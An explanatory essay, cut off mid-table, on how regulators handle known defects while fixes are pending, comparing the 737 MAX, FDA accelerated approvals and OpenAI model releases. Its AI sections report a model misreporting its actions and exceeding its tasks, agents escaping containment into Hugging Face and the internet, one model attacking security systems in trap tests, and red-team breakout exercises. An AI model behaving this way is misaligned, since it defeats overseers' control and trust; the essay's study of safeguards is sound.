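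Unlike a capacitor, attackers also adapt. If someone finds a wording that gets past the filter and publishes it, both the number of attempts and the share that succeed may rise suddenly. Suppose this happens on day 60 of the example and the filter then stops only half of the attempts. Extending the deadline from 60 to 120 days would then add 30 expected misuses instead of 3, even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

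Aviation engineers have methods for estimating risks that grow with time. For fatigue cracks in aluminium, the FAA uses a curve on which an aircraft twice as old is eight times as likely to fail on its next flight. The curve is reliable because metal fatigue is well understood. Nobody has a comparable curve for how quickly attackers learn, so an AI evaluator would do better to require an updated risk estimate whenever someone publishes a new attack than to forecast attacks.

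Failures in AI are also closely correlated. Users of a hosted model normally share the same model and filter, so an attack that works for one user is likely to work for others. In the example, the filter might miss one misuse in 20, more or less at random. The expected number of missed misuses in 60 days is then 3, and the actual number will probably be close to that. Alternatively, the filter might stop every misuse unless an attacker has found a complete way around it, with a 1 in 20 chance that this has already happened. The expected number is still 3, but the actual number will most likely be zero, with a 5 per cent chance of 60.

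Aircraft of one type share design errors too, but the conditions that trigger an error usually arise on different days for different flights, so the regulator may have time to ground the rest after the first accident. Developers can withdraw a hosted model even faster, but only if they learn of the attack.

An average is least useful when a single event could be catastrophic. The formula treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of 3,000 deaths as equivalent to three certain deaths. In aviation this is tolerable because the number of people on board limits most of the harm from one crash. A model that gave real help to someone building a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths at once, and no later period of safe operation would make up for those deaths.

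### Deciding with poor numbers

An evaluator who cannot estimate a rate precisely may still be able to give a plausible range. Suppose the filter in the example stops between 80 and 95 per cent of misuses, so that the expected number in 60 days is between 3 and 12. The release can go ahead if the evaluator would accept 15, but not if the evaluator would accept only 2. The range does not settle the decision only when the limit is between 3 and 12. For aircraft risks whose range straddles the guideline, the National Academies suggest collecting more data or relying more on other protection, such as safety margins and backups.

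The FAA discourages deliberately pessimistic estimates because it has to rank many defects against one another, and an inflated estimate for one could draw staff away from a worse one. It recommends varying one or two uncertain inputs at a time and warns against setting them all to their worst values. An AI evaluator deciding on a single release has less need for a fair ranking and more reason to look at the pessimistic case. But the FAA's warning still applies, because an evaluator who assumes the worst about every input is unlikely to approve any release.

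The developer can also limit use, the term in the formula that it controls most directly. If it first releases the model to a tenth of its users, and they make a tenth of the attempts, the expected number of misuses that get past the weaker filter in 60 days falls from 12 to 1.2. The developer can then expand access in stages, provided the evaluator approves each stage.

A first stage without incidents is only limited evidence that the filter works. If misuses occur independently, there is about a 30 per cent chance of seeing none in those 60 days even with the weaker filter. Early users may also be trusted customers, with attackers arriving only when the general public gets access. The evaluator should therefore keep testing the filter during the first stage rather than wait for incidents.

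If a single successful misuse of a defect would be catastrophic, neither bounds nor a staged release makes the defect acceptable. The FAA's ceiling on individual risk is a better model for such defects than its fleet average, because no passenger flight is acceptable above the ceiling, however few flights there are or however soon the fix is due. An AI evaluator could similarly refuse to defer the fix for any defect that gives an ordinary user substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction. The evaluator would still have to judge what counts as substantial help, but would not have to calculate how long to tolerate the defect.

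### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, to carry out complex tasks with less human help.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own tests found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

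The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. The same persistence could plausibly make a model more likely to exceed its instructions. Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off.

OpenAI could in principle have released the model on conditions, such as requiring a person to approve every action outside a narrow list, but the waiting-risk formula suggests why that might have been a poor choice. The faults appeared in the kind of work the model was meant to do, so harm would not have depended on rare attackers, and use in ChatGPT and Codex would have made the exposure large. Human supervision, the obvious interim mitigation, works less well when the model misreports its actions. A supervisor would have needed independent logs of the model's actions and time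 to read them, which would have removed much of the benefit of an autonomous assistant.

Waiting also had relatively few drawbacks because customers had recent alternatives. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and had just added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The decision would have been harder if GPT-6.1 Astra had been replacing a model with a worse defect, because users would have faced more risk during the delay.

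This explanation is an inference from the reported faults. Neither Rai nor NDTV Profit gives the failure rates or a figure for the standard the model missed, which OpenAI sets itself. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch over a defect, but outsiders cannot use it to predict how serious a defect would have to be to stop another launch.

Withholding a release does not eliminate exposure if the company's own staff keep running the model. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, Israel National News reported. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An inspector who counts only customers' use would miss this kind of harm.

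## Interim mitigations and how they fail

The waiting-risk formula includes the share of harm that the interim mitigation fails to stop. That share depends on how the mitigation works, and there are five main kinds of mitigation.

| What the mitigation does | Engineering example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits who uses the system | A damaged ferry sails to the repair yard with its crew but no passengers. | A developer gives a model's strongest hacking functions only to testers it has vetted. |
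| Limits what the system can reach | A ship with a thinned hull plate carries less cargo and stays in sheltered waters. | A model runs on computers with no connection to the internet. |
| Detects a failure and stops it | Mechanics measure a crack in a wing every week and ground the aircraft if it grows. | A classifier screens each conversation and cuts off suspect ones. |
| Adds a human procedure | Pilots learn to switch off a system that malfunctions in flight. | A user reviews an AI agent's next action before the agent continues. |
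| Keeps withdrawal possible | A regulator can ground every aircraft of one type. | A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. |

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a similar toolkit for AI developers who discover a danger after release. It also includes limits on how often each customer can use a model, which slow the harm without cutting anyone off. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company learns that AI agents running on its model are trying to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores an old cap on requests per hour but exempts customers such as emergency services, for whom an interruption could be dangerous.

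A developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself, for example by filtering the training data. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the effectiveness of this approach is still uncertain, though it would be a permanent fix if it worked reliably. The same biology that helps a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a pathogen. Developers therefore rely more on measures they apply after deployment, so a temporary mitigation may have to stay in place for years.

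Limits on users fail when an approved user proves untrustworthy or loses control of an account, and limits on reach fail when engineers overlook a connection. Detection works only if the failure is recognisable and slow enough to stop. A crack in a wing may grow over months, so a weekly inspection can catch it. A user can read a harmful answer within seconds, so a filter has to act before the answer appears. A human procedure is often the quickest mitigation to introduce because nobody has to change the product, but it is the hardest to assess because it depends on what people notice, what they know and how much time they have.

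Withdrawal prevents no harm until someone carries it out, so it is mainly a backup for the other measures. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a new model may become harder to withdraw as customers come to depend on it. They advise developers to put the right to restrict a model into their contracts and to agree on fallback options in advance. Their advice does not cover open-source models, for which they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, so it cannot count on any of the five kinds of mitigation for that model.

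### The Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash

In 2018 the FAA relied on a procedure for pilots while Boeing redesigned faulty software on its 737 MAX airliner, but the procedure did not prevent a second crash.

The first crash was on 29 October 2018, when Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the next five months in detail. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They judge Boeing and the FAA severely, but cite internal emails, presentations and interviews that readers can weigh for themselves.

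The defect was in software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on the Lion Air flight. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. They had probably never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had removed it from the flight manual with the FAA's approval.

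On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive to the aircraft's operators. It required crews to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser if the stabiliser moved without a command and they saw certain other signs, such as disagreeing airspeed readings. The checklist includes turning off the stabiliser's electric controls with two switches.

The FAA could act within nine days of the crash because the procedure needed no new parts or software. It had already decided that the permanent fix would be to redesign MCAS. On 27 November, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the new software would take "maybe six weeks-ish". By December, the FAA expected it in July 2019.

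### The FAA's risk estimate

On 3 December, the FAA used its risk method, TARAM, to estimate what would happen if the aircraft kept flying with the crew procedure but without new software. It assumed that pilots would fail to respond correctly to one in 100 MCAS malfunctions. For a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths.

That is about one crash every two years, but the fleet was still small in 2018, and the FAA planned to wait only months. Fifteen crashes in 4,800 × 30 aircraft-years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. If an average of 360 aircraft flew for the eight months to July 2019, the expected number of crashes during the wait was roughly 0.025, or a chance of about 1 in 40. With more than 190 deaths per crash, that is about 5 expected deaths, well above the guideline of 1 in the FAA's recent draft handbook.

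This result depends on the assumption that crews would fail in only 1 case in 100, which the committee considered far too optimistic. If they failed in one case out of four, the same calculation would give about 0.6 crashes before July. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the US Transportation Department, the FAA's parent department, later found a lack of quantifiable data on human factors. The engineers therefore had little basis for the crew failure rate, the most important number in their estimate.

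Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, increasing the number with the defect by more than half, to 387. Halting deliveries would have limited the exposure without grounding any aircraft already in service.

The committee could not establish which senior FAA leaders knew about the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. He defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying by arguing that pilots are part of the system.

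### What Boeing had not told the FAA and pilots

The FAA seems not to have had a test result that was highly relevant to its own mitigation. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance gives pilots four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but told the committee that it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA.

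In 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power to move the stabiliser, without repeating its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not.

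Boeing described the gaps in its analysis to the FAA on 17 December 2018, six days after an FAA review board had considered the risk estimate. The FAA left the aircraft in service and began its first detailed review of MCAS in January. The Columbian reported that FAA staff found Boeing's information too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to understand fully how the system worked. Yet their draft report found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. The FAA had not finished the report when the second aircraft crashed.

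One of the warning signs listed in the directive, an alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, worked on fewer than 20 per cent of the aircraft because of a software error. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and decided on its own to defer the fix until 2020. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

The FAA also removed the name MCAS from the directive, though its staff had included it in a draft. Stephen Dickson, who later led the agency, said an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser rather than work out its cause. Three days after the directive, under pressure from airlines, Boeing sent operators a description of MCAS. Airlines had this description before the second crash, but the FAA had not required pilots to train for an MCAS failure.

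### Why the procedure failed

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. An angle-of-attack sensor had again failed and set off MCAS.

The false reading also set off several alarms, including a violent shaking of the control column that warns of a stall. The crew had to work out from confusing signs which checklist applied. The US National Transportation Safety Board later observed that Boeing had not accounted for these alarms when it assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. The committee also cites a doctoral study that found pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock. The same sensor fault therefore created the emergency and made the procedure harder for the pilots to carry out.

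Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Pilots who did not know how MCAS worked would therefore take longer to diagnose the problem. The FAA reasoned that crews did not need to know the cause if the remedy was the same. That reasoning is sound only if crews can tell when to apply the remedy. A simulator test with ordinary airline pilots and the full set of alarms could have shown whether they can.

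Pilots could struggle to correct the problem as well as to recognise it. The Ethiopian crew turned off the stabiliser's electric controls but then could not move the stabiliser back by hand. A test that ended when the pilots found the right checklist would not have revealed this.

Meanwhile, Boeing was arguing that pilots needed very little training on the new software. In January 2019 it proposed that they only read material about MCAS. On 1 March, the FAA agreed to evaluate this proposal in simulators, but warned Boeing that the material might not be enough. The second crash happened on 10 March, three days before the tests were due.

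On 11 March, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data to justify action. Several of them grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. According to AVweb, the Transportation Department found that the FAA had delayed action to obtain and interpret more detailed data, and had not overridden its staff's recommendations. The FAA should have grounded the aircraft first and studied the data afterwards, because the 737 MAX had crashed twice in under five months, the second time with the mitigation in place. Waiting for data would have been reasonable for an aircraft with a long safety record.

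In 2021, EASA let the 737 MAX return to service in Europe with redesigned software, although a further improvement to the angle-of-attack system was still to come. This second deferral was easier to defend because Boeing had already changed the software that caused the crashes, so the outstanding work would add a margin of safety to a repaired aircraft.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

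When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, one of its main mitigations was to limit who could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get them. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work.

The restriction was temporary, but OpenAI's announcement did not include a date or test result that would end it, and no permanent fix is due. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to widen access, and it decides when to do so.

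The restriction also depends on other safeguards. Customers outside the group still use Astra, and mainly the model's refusals and OpenAI's classifiers appear to keep them from its strongest functions. If those safeguards fail, these customers could use those functions too.

OpenAI measured some of these protections. Besides testing refusals, it set traps to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. The traps used the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and that Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

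These results are encouraging about how Astra behaves on its own, unless it detected that the traps were tests. They help little in predicting whether a skilled attacker could misuse the public version or whether the approved testers will protect their accounts.

OpenAI also monitors Astra in use and automatically stops actions that appear unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, it may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. In products that other companies build on the model, the task stops. Asking the user gives an untrained person a role in the safeguard, much as the FAA's directive gave pilots one. OpenAI expects some false alarms, including on work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. Users who see many false alarms may start approving actions without reading them.

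OpenAI judged that these safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also expects them to obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately wants, and plans to adjust them. Each time OpenAI loosens a safeguard, it would need to repeat the tests because the earlier results would be less relevant.

### OpenAI's training pause

Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

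Press reports differ on the date of the incident behind the pause. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* says training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. The Press Trust of India gave that date for the incident itself. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to events in the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

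OpenAI had already paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said it reviewed each paused research task before letting it resume, and that some needed further changes first. It restarted the large run on 28 August. The September incident came about three weeks later, so the summer's reviews and changes had left at least one gap.

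During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, and OpenAI fixed them before training resumed. The company told the press that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route, which a more capable model might find.

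One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it affected security. They had not released a new version, however, so its users remained exposed for months after the fix.

The pause was temporary, but neither The Straits Times nor Asianet Newsable gives an end date for the bar on internet access. While training is paused, exposure falls sharply, so a developer depends much less on its other safeguards. But a pause delays the company's main work, which creates pressure to end it, and OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough.

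On 22 October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review of some of the same defences earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

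### Judging a mitigation before relying on it

Before accepting an interim mitigation, an inspector should see a measurement of its effect in realistic conditions. A crew procedure, for example, should be tested on ordinary airline pilots, with all the alarms the failure would trigger and no warning of what is about to go wrong. The inspector also has to control the test. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the 737 MAX's recertification.

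A mitigation should also not share a cause with the defect. OpenAI's bar on internet access only partly meets this standard, because staff have to configure it correctly and a configuration error led to the September incident. Monitoring helps because it can raise an alarm even if the bar fails, unless the same mistake disables both.

Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10 per cent if the same requests defeat both. An inspector who tests the filters separately and multiplies their miss rates could therefore underestimate the risk tenfold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards singly, to locate a weakness, and together, to see how they behave as a system.

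Somebody also has to notice when the mitigation stops working. On most 737 MAX aircraft, the missing sensor alert looked the same as a working alert that had not been triggered. Building managers avoid this problem by testing fire alarms regularly. An AI developer can likewise test its filter by sending it known dangerous requests every day and counting how many it blocks.

The inspector and the applicant should also agree in advance on what to do when evidence of a failure is unclear. OpenAI's rules for its own research are a good model. Help Net Security reported that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Under a similar rule, the FAA would have grounded the 737 MAX on the day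 of the second crash. An hour is still a long time for an agent that can take many actions a minute, so the most dangerous actions need an automatic stop.

Finally, the applicant must be able to sustain the mitigation until the fix arrives, which is often later than planned. Pilots can stay alert to a new danger for a few weeks, but their attention fades over months, and new pilots who missed the original warning join. The second 737 MAX crash came two months after Boeing's six-week estimate for the new software had run out, and the FAA did not expect the software for another four months. AI developers face similar strain because monitoring takes computing power, reviewers get tired, and customers complain about interruptions. An inspector should ask whether the applicant could sustain the mitigation for twice the planned time and, if not, should allow less use of the system from the start.

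## Deadlines, extensions and enforcement

A permanent fix can be late because the work is harder than the engineers expected, but temporary approvals also last because people come to rely on a product once it is on sale. Airlines sell tickets for next summer, doctors plan treatments, and companies build their own software on an AI model. If the inspector withdraws the product, these people suffer at once and know to blame the inspector. Few of the people whom the defect may harm press the inspector to enforce a deadline, because they don't yet know who they are.

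The applicant may also gain from delay. Suppose each month of delay saves a company $2 million, because its engineers can work on other products, but carries a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $1 million a month, so the company gains $1 million on average for each month it waits.

Now suppose there is no fine, but permission to sell the product ends automatically on the deadline, and the product earns $20 million a month. A month's delay would save the company $2 million but cost it $20 million. The threat deters delay only if the company believes that permission will end. If it thinks the inspector is 95 per cent likely to grant an extension, the expected loss falls to $1 million, which is less than the $2 million it saves by delaying.

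| Consequence of a month's delay | Saving | Expected cost | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent chance of a $10 million fine | $2 million | $1 million | Gains $1 million |
| Permission ends, and the company loses a month's earnings | $2 million | $20 million | Loses $18 million |
| The same, but with a 95 per cent chance of an extension | $2 million | $1 million | Gains $1 million |

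With these figures, automatic expiry deters delay only if the chance of an extension is below 90 per cent. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which give a careful company other reasons to hurry. It also assumes that the applicant can choose its pace, which a company that has run into a hard technical problem cannot do.

Some extensions are justified, for example when patients have no other drug. An inspector can still make extensions unattractive to an applicant that is merely slow. The inspector could require the applicant to explain the delay, show by a new test that the interim mitigation still works, and accept a lower limit on use until the fix arrives. The applicant should also have to apply well before the deadline, because a request made the day before leaves users no time to switch to something else and is hard for the inspector to refuse.

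Conditional status for US defence contractors expires automatically after 180 days. Most regulators instead have to decide to act when a deadline passes, and drug regulation has the best records of what happens when they don't.

### Drugs approved before the final trial

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. The company can show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result or a scan, that is reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or feel better, instead of showing that benefit directly. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real, usually while doctors are already prescribing the drug. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that the studies behind accelerated approvals often have few patients and no control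 group, which makes the confirmatory trial especially important.

According to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), the FDA's drug centre granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late.

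Most of the unfinished trials were therefore not yet due, and the 35 overdue cases were about 13 per cent of all approvals. But the count leaves out companies that finished late. A study in *JAMA Health Forum*, which HCPLive summarised, found that companies missed the agreed date for most confirmatory trials. The study could not identify the reasons for the delays, but observed that manufacturers "face few consequences" for them.

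Companies with overdue trials were still selling their drugs. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs from 2018 to 2021, or about $250 million per drug per year. Some of this spending came before the trials were due, so the total does not measure the cost of delay, but it indicates how much a company could lose if a trial finished promptly and found no benefit.

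Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, is an example of how long the process can take. The FDA approved it in 2011. BioPharma Dive reported that its confirmatory trial finished in 2019, 64 months late, and did not confirm the benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the hearing did not take place until October 2022. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, about four years after the trial ended and after doctors had been able to prescribe the drug for twelve years.

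The approval did not lapse when the company missed the trial's due date or when the trial clearly failed. FDA staff had to build a case for withdrawal and win it. A hearing protects a company and its patients from losing a useful drug because of one badly run trial. But the drug stays on sale in the meantime, so the company has an incentive to ask for a hearing even if it expects to lose.

Approval can slow the trial, because a patient who can get the drug from a pharmacy has little reason to join a study in which half the participants receive a placebo. Companies can avoid much of this problem by recruiting patients before the drug goes on sale.

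In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power to insist on this. RAPS, the news service of a professional body for regulatory staff, explains that the FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Companies must also report on their progress every six months. The law also clarified how the FDA withdraws an approval.

Some evidence suggests that the first of these powers will help. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished sooner when companies had started them before approval. The study could not show that the early start caused the difference, because companies may start early with the drugs they are most confident in. It also found that a quarter of the drugs offered low clinical benefit when the FDA converted them to full approval.

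Accelerated approvals outside cancer still take years to confirm. AJMC, a managed care journal, reported on 50 of them. The FDA had converted 19 to full approval and withdrawn 3, while 28 were still waiting after a median of 3.7 years on the market. Many of the 28 were probably on schedule, because the schedules were long. The median plan allowed more than 4.6 years before the company submitted its confirmatory trial.

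Of the 19 conversions, ten again relied on surrogate measures, and seven used the same endpoint as the original approval. A second trial with the same surrogate can show that the first result was not due to chance, but it can't show that patients live longer or feel better.

In some cases the main mistake may have been the approval itself. The HHS inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 drugs and questioned the FDA's handling of three, including Makena. The concerns included reliance on analyses that were not planned before the trial and approvals despite objections from the FDA's own staff (Pharmacy Times, 2025). A firmer deadline would have exposed such mistakes earlier but would not have prevented them.

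### What patients gain from early access

The main argument for accelerated approval is that patients also die waiting for treatments. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a white paper from a US institute that assesses the value of medicines, credits the programme with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, a treatment for chronic myeloid leukaemia. Merck says patients received its cancer drug Keytruda about three years sooner than under the traditional process.

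The same paper cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. Some patients could have gained much more and many others nothing, and Merck, which produced the estimate, has an obvious interest in it. Even so, if the FDA had always insisted on the final trial, it would have denied some patients treatments that worked.

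This is a good argument for giving patients promising drugs early, but a much weaker defence of late trials, because patients would have had the same early access if the companies had finished on time. Early access and timely trials conflict only when the FDA makes a company start its trial before approval and the start takes months to arrange. If the disease kills within a year, the FDA may reasonably let the trial start after approval.

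### A new deadline for the 737 MAX

The spending law that strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022 also relaxed a deadline for Boeing. In 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress had passed a law on how cockpits alert pilots to faults. The U.S. Code section *Flight crew alerting* barred the Federal Aviation Administration from certifying a new airliner from 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguished warnings from less urgent messages and helped the crew decide what to do first. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, and neither had such a system.

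Congress exempted every aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for certification before 27 December 2020, including both of these Boeing aircraft. If Congress had enforced the deadline, Boeing would have had to redesign both cockpits, and pilots who fly several versions of the MAX would have had to switch between two alerting systems.

In exchange, it required two improvements on all versions of the MAX, including aircraft already in service. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which gives the aircraft another source for the measurement that went wrong in both crashes. The other lets pilots shut off stall and overspeed alerts, so that a false alarm doesn't distract them throughout an emergency. AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* (2022) reported that the manufacturer, not the airlines, would pay for the retrofits.

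The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets two deadlines, both counted from the certification of the MAX 10. After one year, the agency may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any new MAX whose design lacks the enhancements. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them.

The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The deadlines are therefore 20 October 2027 for new aircraft and 20 October 2029 for the whole fleet. Boeing expects to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2027.

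If an airline has not modified an aircraft by October 2029, it cannot legally fly that aircraft, and no official has to decide whether to ground it. This is a stronger consequence than a fine. It also gives airlines a reason to press Boeing for the parts, because they would lose the use of their aircraft without them.

A weakness of the law was that the retrofit deadlines ran from the MAX 10's certification, which came almost four years after the law passed. Boeing had little reason to delay the certificate deliberately, since customers had ordered 1,555 of the aircraft, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). But problems specific to the MAX 10 also postponed the date by which airlines had to improve hundreds of other aircraft already carrying passengers. If the last of those aircraft is retrofitted at the 2029 deadline, that will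 be more than ten years after the second crash. Congress could have prevented this postponement by adding a fixed date and applying whichever deadline came first.

The 2029 deadline could also move. Congress has already relaxed the alerting rule once, in a law dated two days after the rule's deadline, and airlines with unmodified aircraft would have a strong case for more time. Regulators grant such requests. Aviation Week's *FAA Extends Deadline For Pratt-Powered 777 Mods* reported in 2026 that the FAA had given airlines until 2033 to upgrade the engine housings on some Boeing 777s, and Boeing until 2029 to finish designing the changes.

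### The exemption Boeing withdrew

Boeing also sought a temporary approval despite a defect in the MAX 7's engine anti-ice system. If pilots leave the system on for more than five minutes in dry air, it can overheat the engine inlet under certain conditions. In the worst case, the inlet could break up and pieces could hit the aircraft. CBS News' *Boeing withdraws request for safety waiver for the 737 Max 7* reported that this had never happened in flight.

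The MAX 8 and MAX 9, already in service, had the same defect. In August 2023, the regulator ordered their pilots to limit use of the system to five minutes in dry air while Boeing worked on a fix. Boeing then asked for the same arrangement for the MAX 7. FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023) describes a request for relief until 31 May 2026, by which time Boeing intended to develop and certify a new design.

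The request had most parts of a well-written condition, including a known defect, an interim mitigation, a permanent fix and a date. The mitigation was the weakest part, because a pilot who flies out of cloud has to remember to turn the system off and nothing in the cockpit prevents the mistake. After the earlier crashes, regulators had reason to doubt a Boeing safeguard that depended on pilots.

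Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, opposed the exemption in a letter to the regulator, arguing that debris could pierce the cabin or cause a loss of control (Duckworth, 2024). She wrote three weeks after a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight, when the public had little trust in Boeing. Boeing withdrew the request within days and promised to fix the system before certification.

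The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, with a redesigned anti-ice system and updated crew alerting. That was about two months after the exemption would have expired. If Boeing had received the exemption and the redesign had taken as long as it did, the FAA would have had to ground the new aircraft or extend the deadline. With the exemption, Boeing might have worked faster because customers were waiting for a retrofit, or more slowly because the MAX 7 was already earning money.

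Boeing's withdrawal of its exemption request for the 737 MAX 7 did nothing for the aircraft already in service. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union, pointed out that hundreds of them were still "dependent on pilot memory", according to The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*. These MAX 8s and MAX 9s had the same defect as the MAX 7 and relied on the same mitigation. Grounding them would have disrupted airlines around the world, whereas keeping the MAX 7 out of service mainly inconvenienced Boeing and customers who had ordered it.

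### Italy's order on ChatGPT

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was one of the first regulators to attach conditions to an AI product already in wide use. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Its concerns included a data breach ten days earlier, the legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of age checks for users.

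On 11 April, the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do for the authority to suspend the ban. The order staggered the dates:

| Date in 2023 | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
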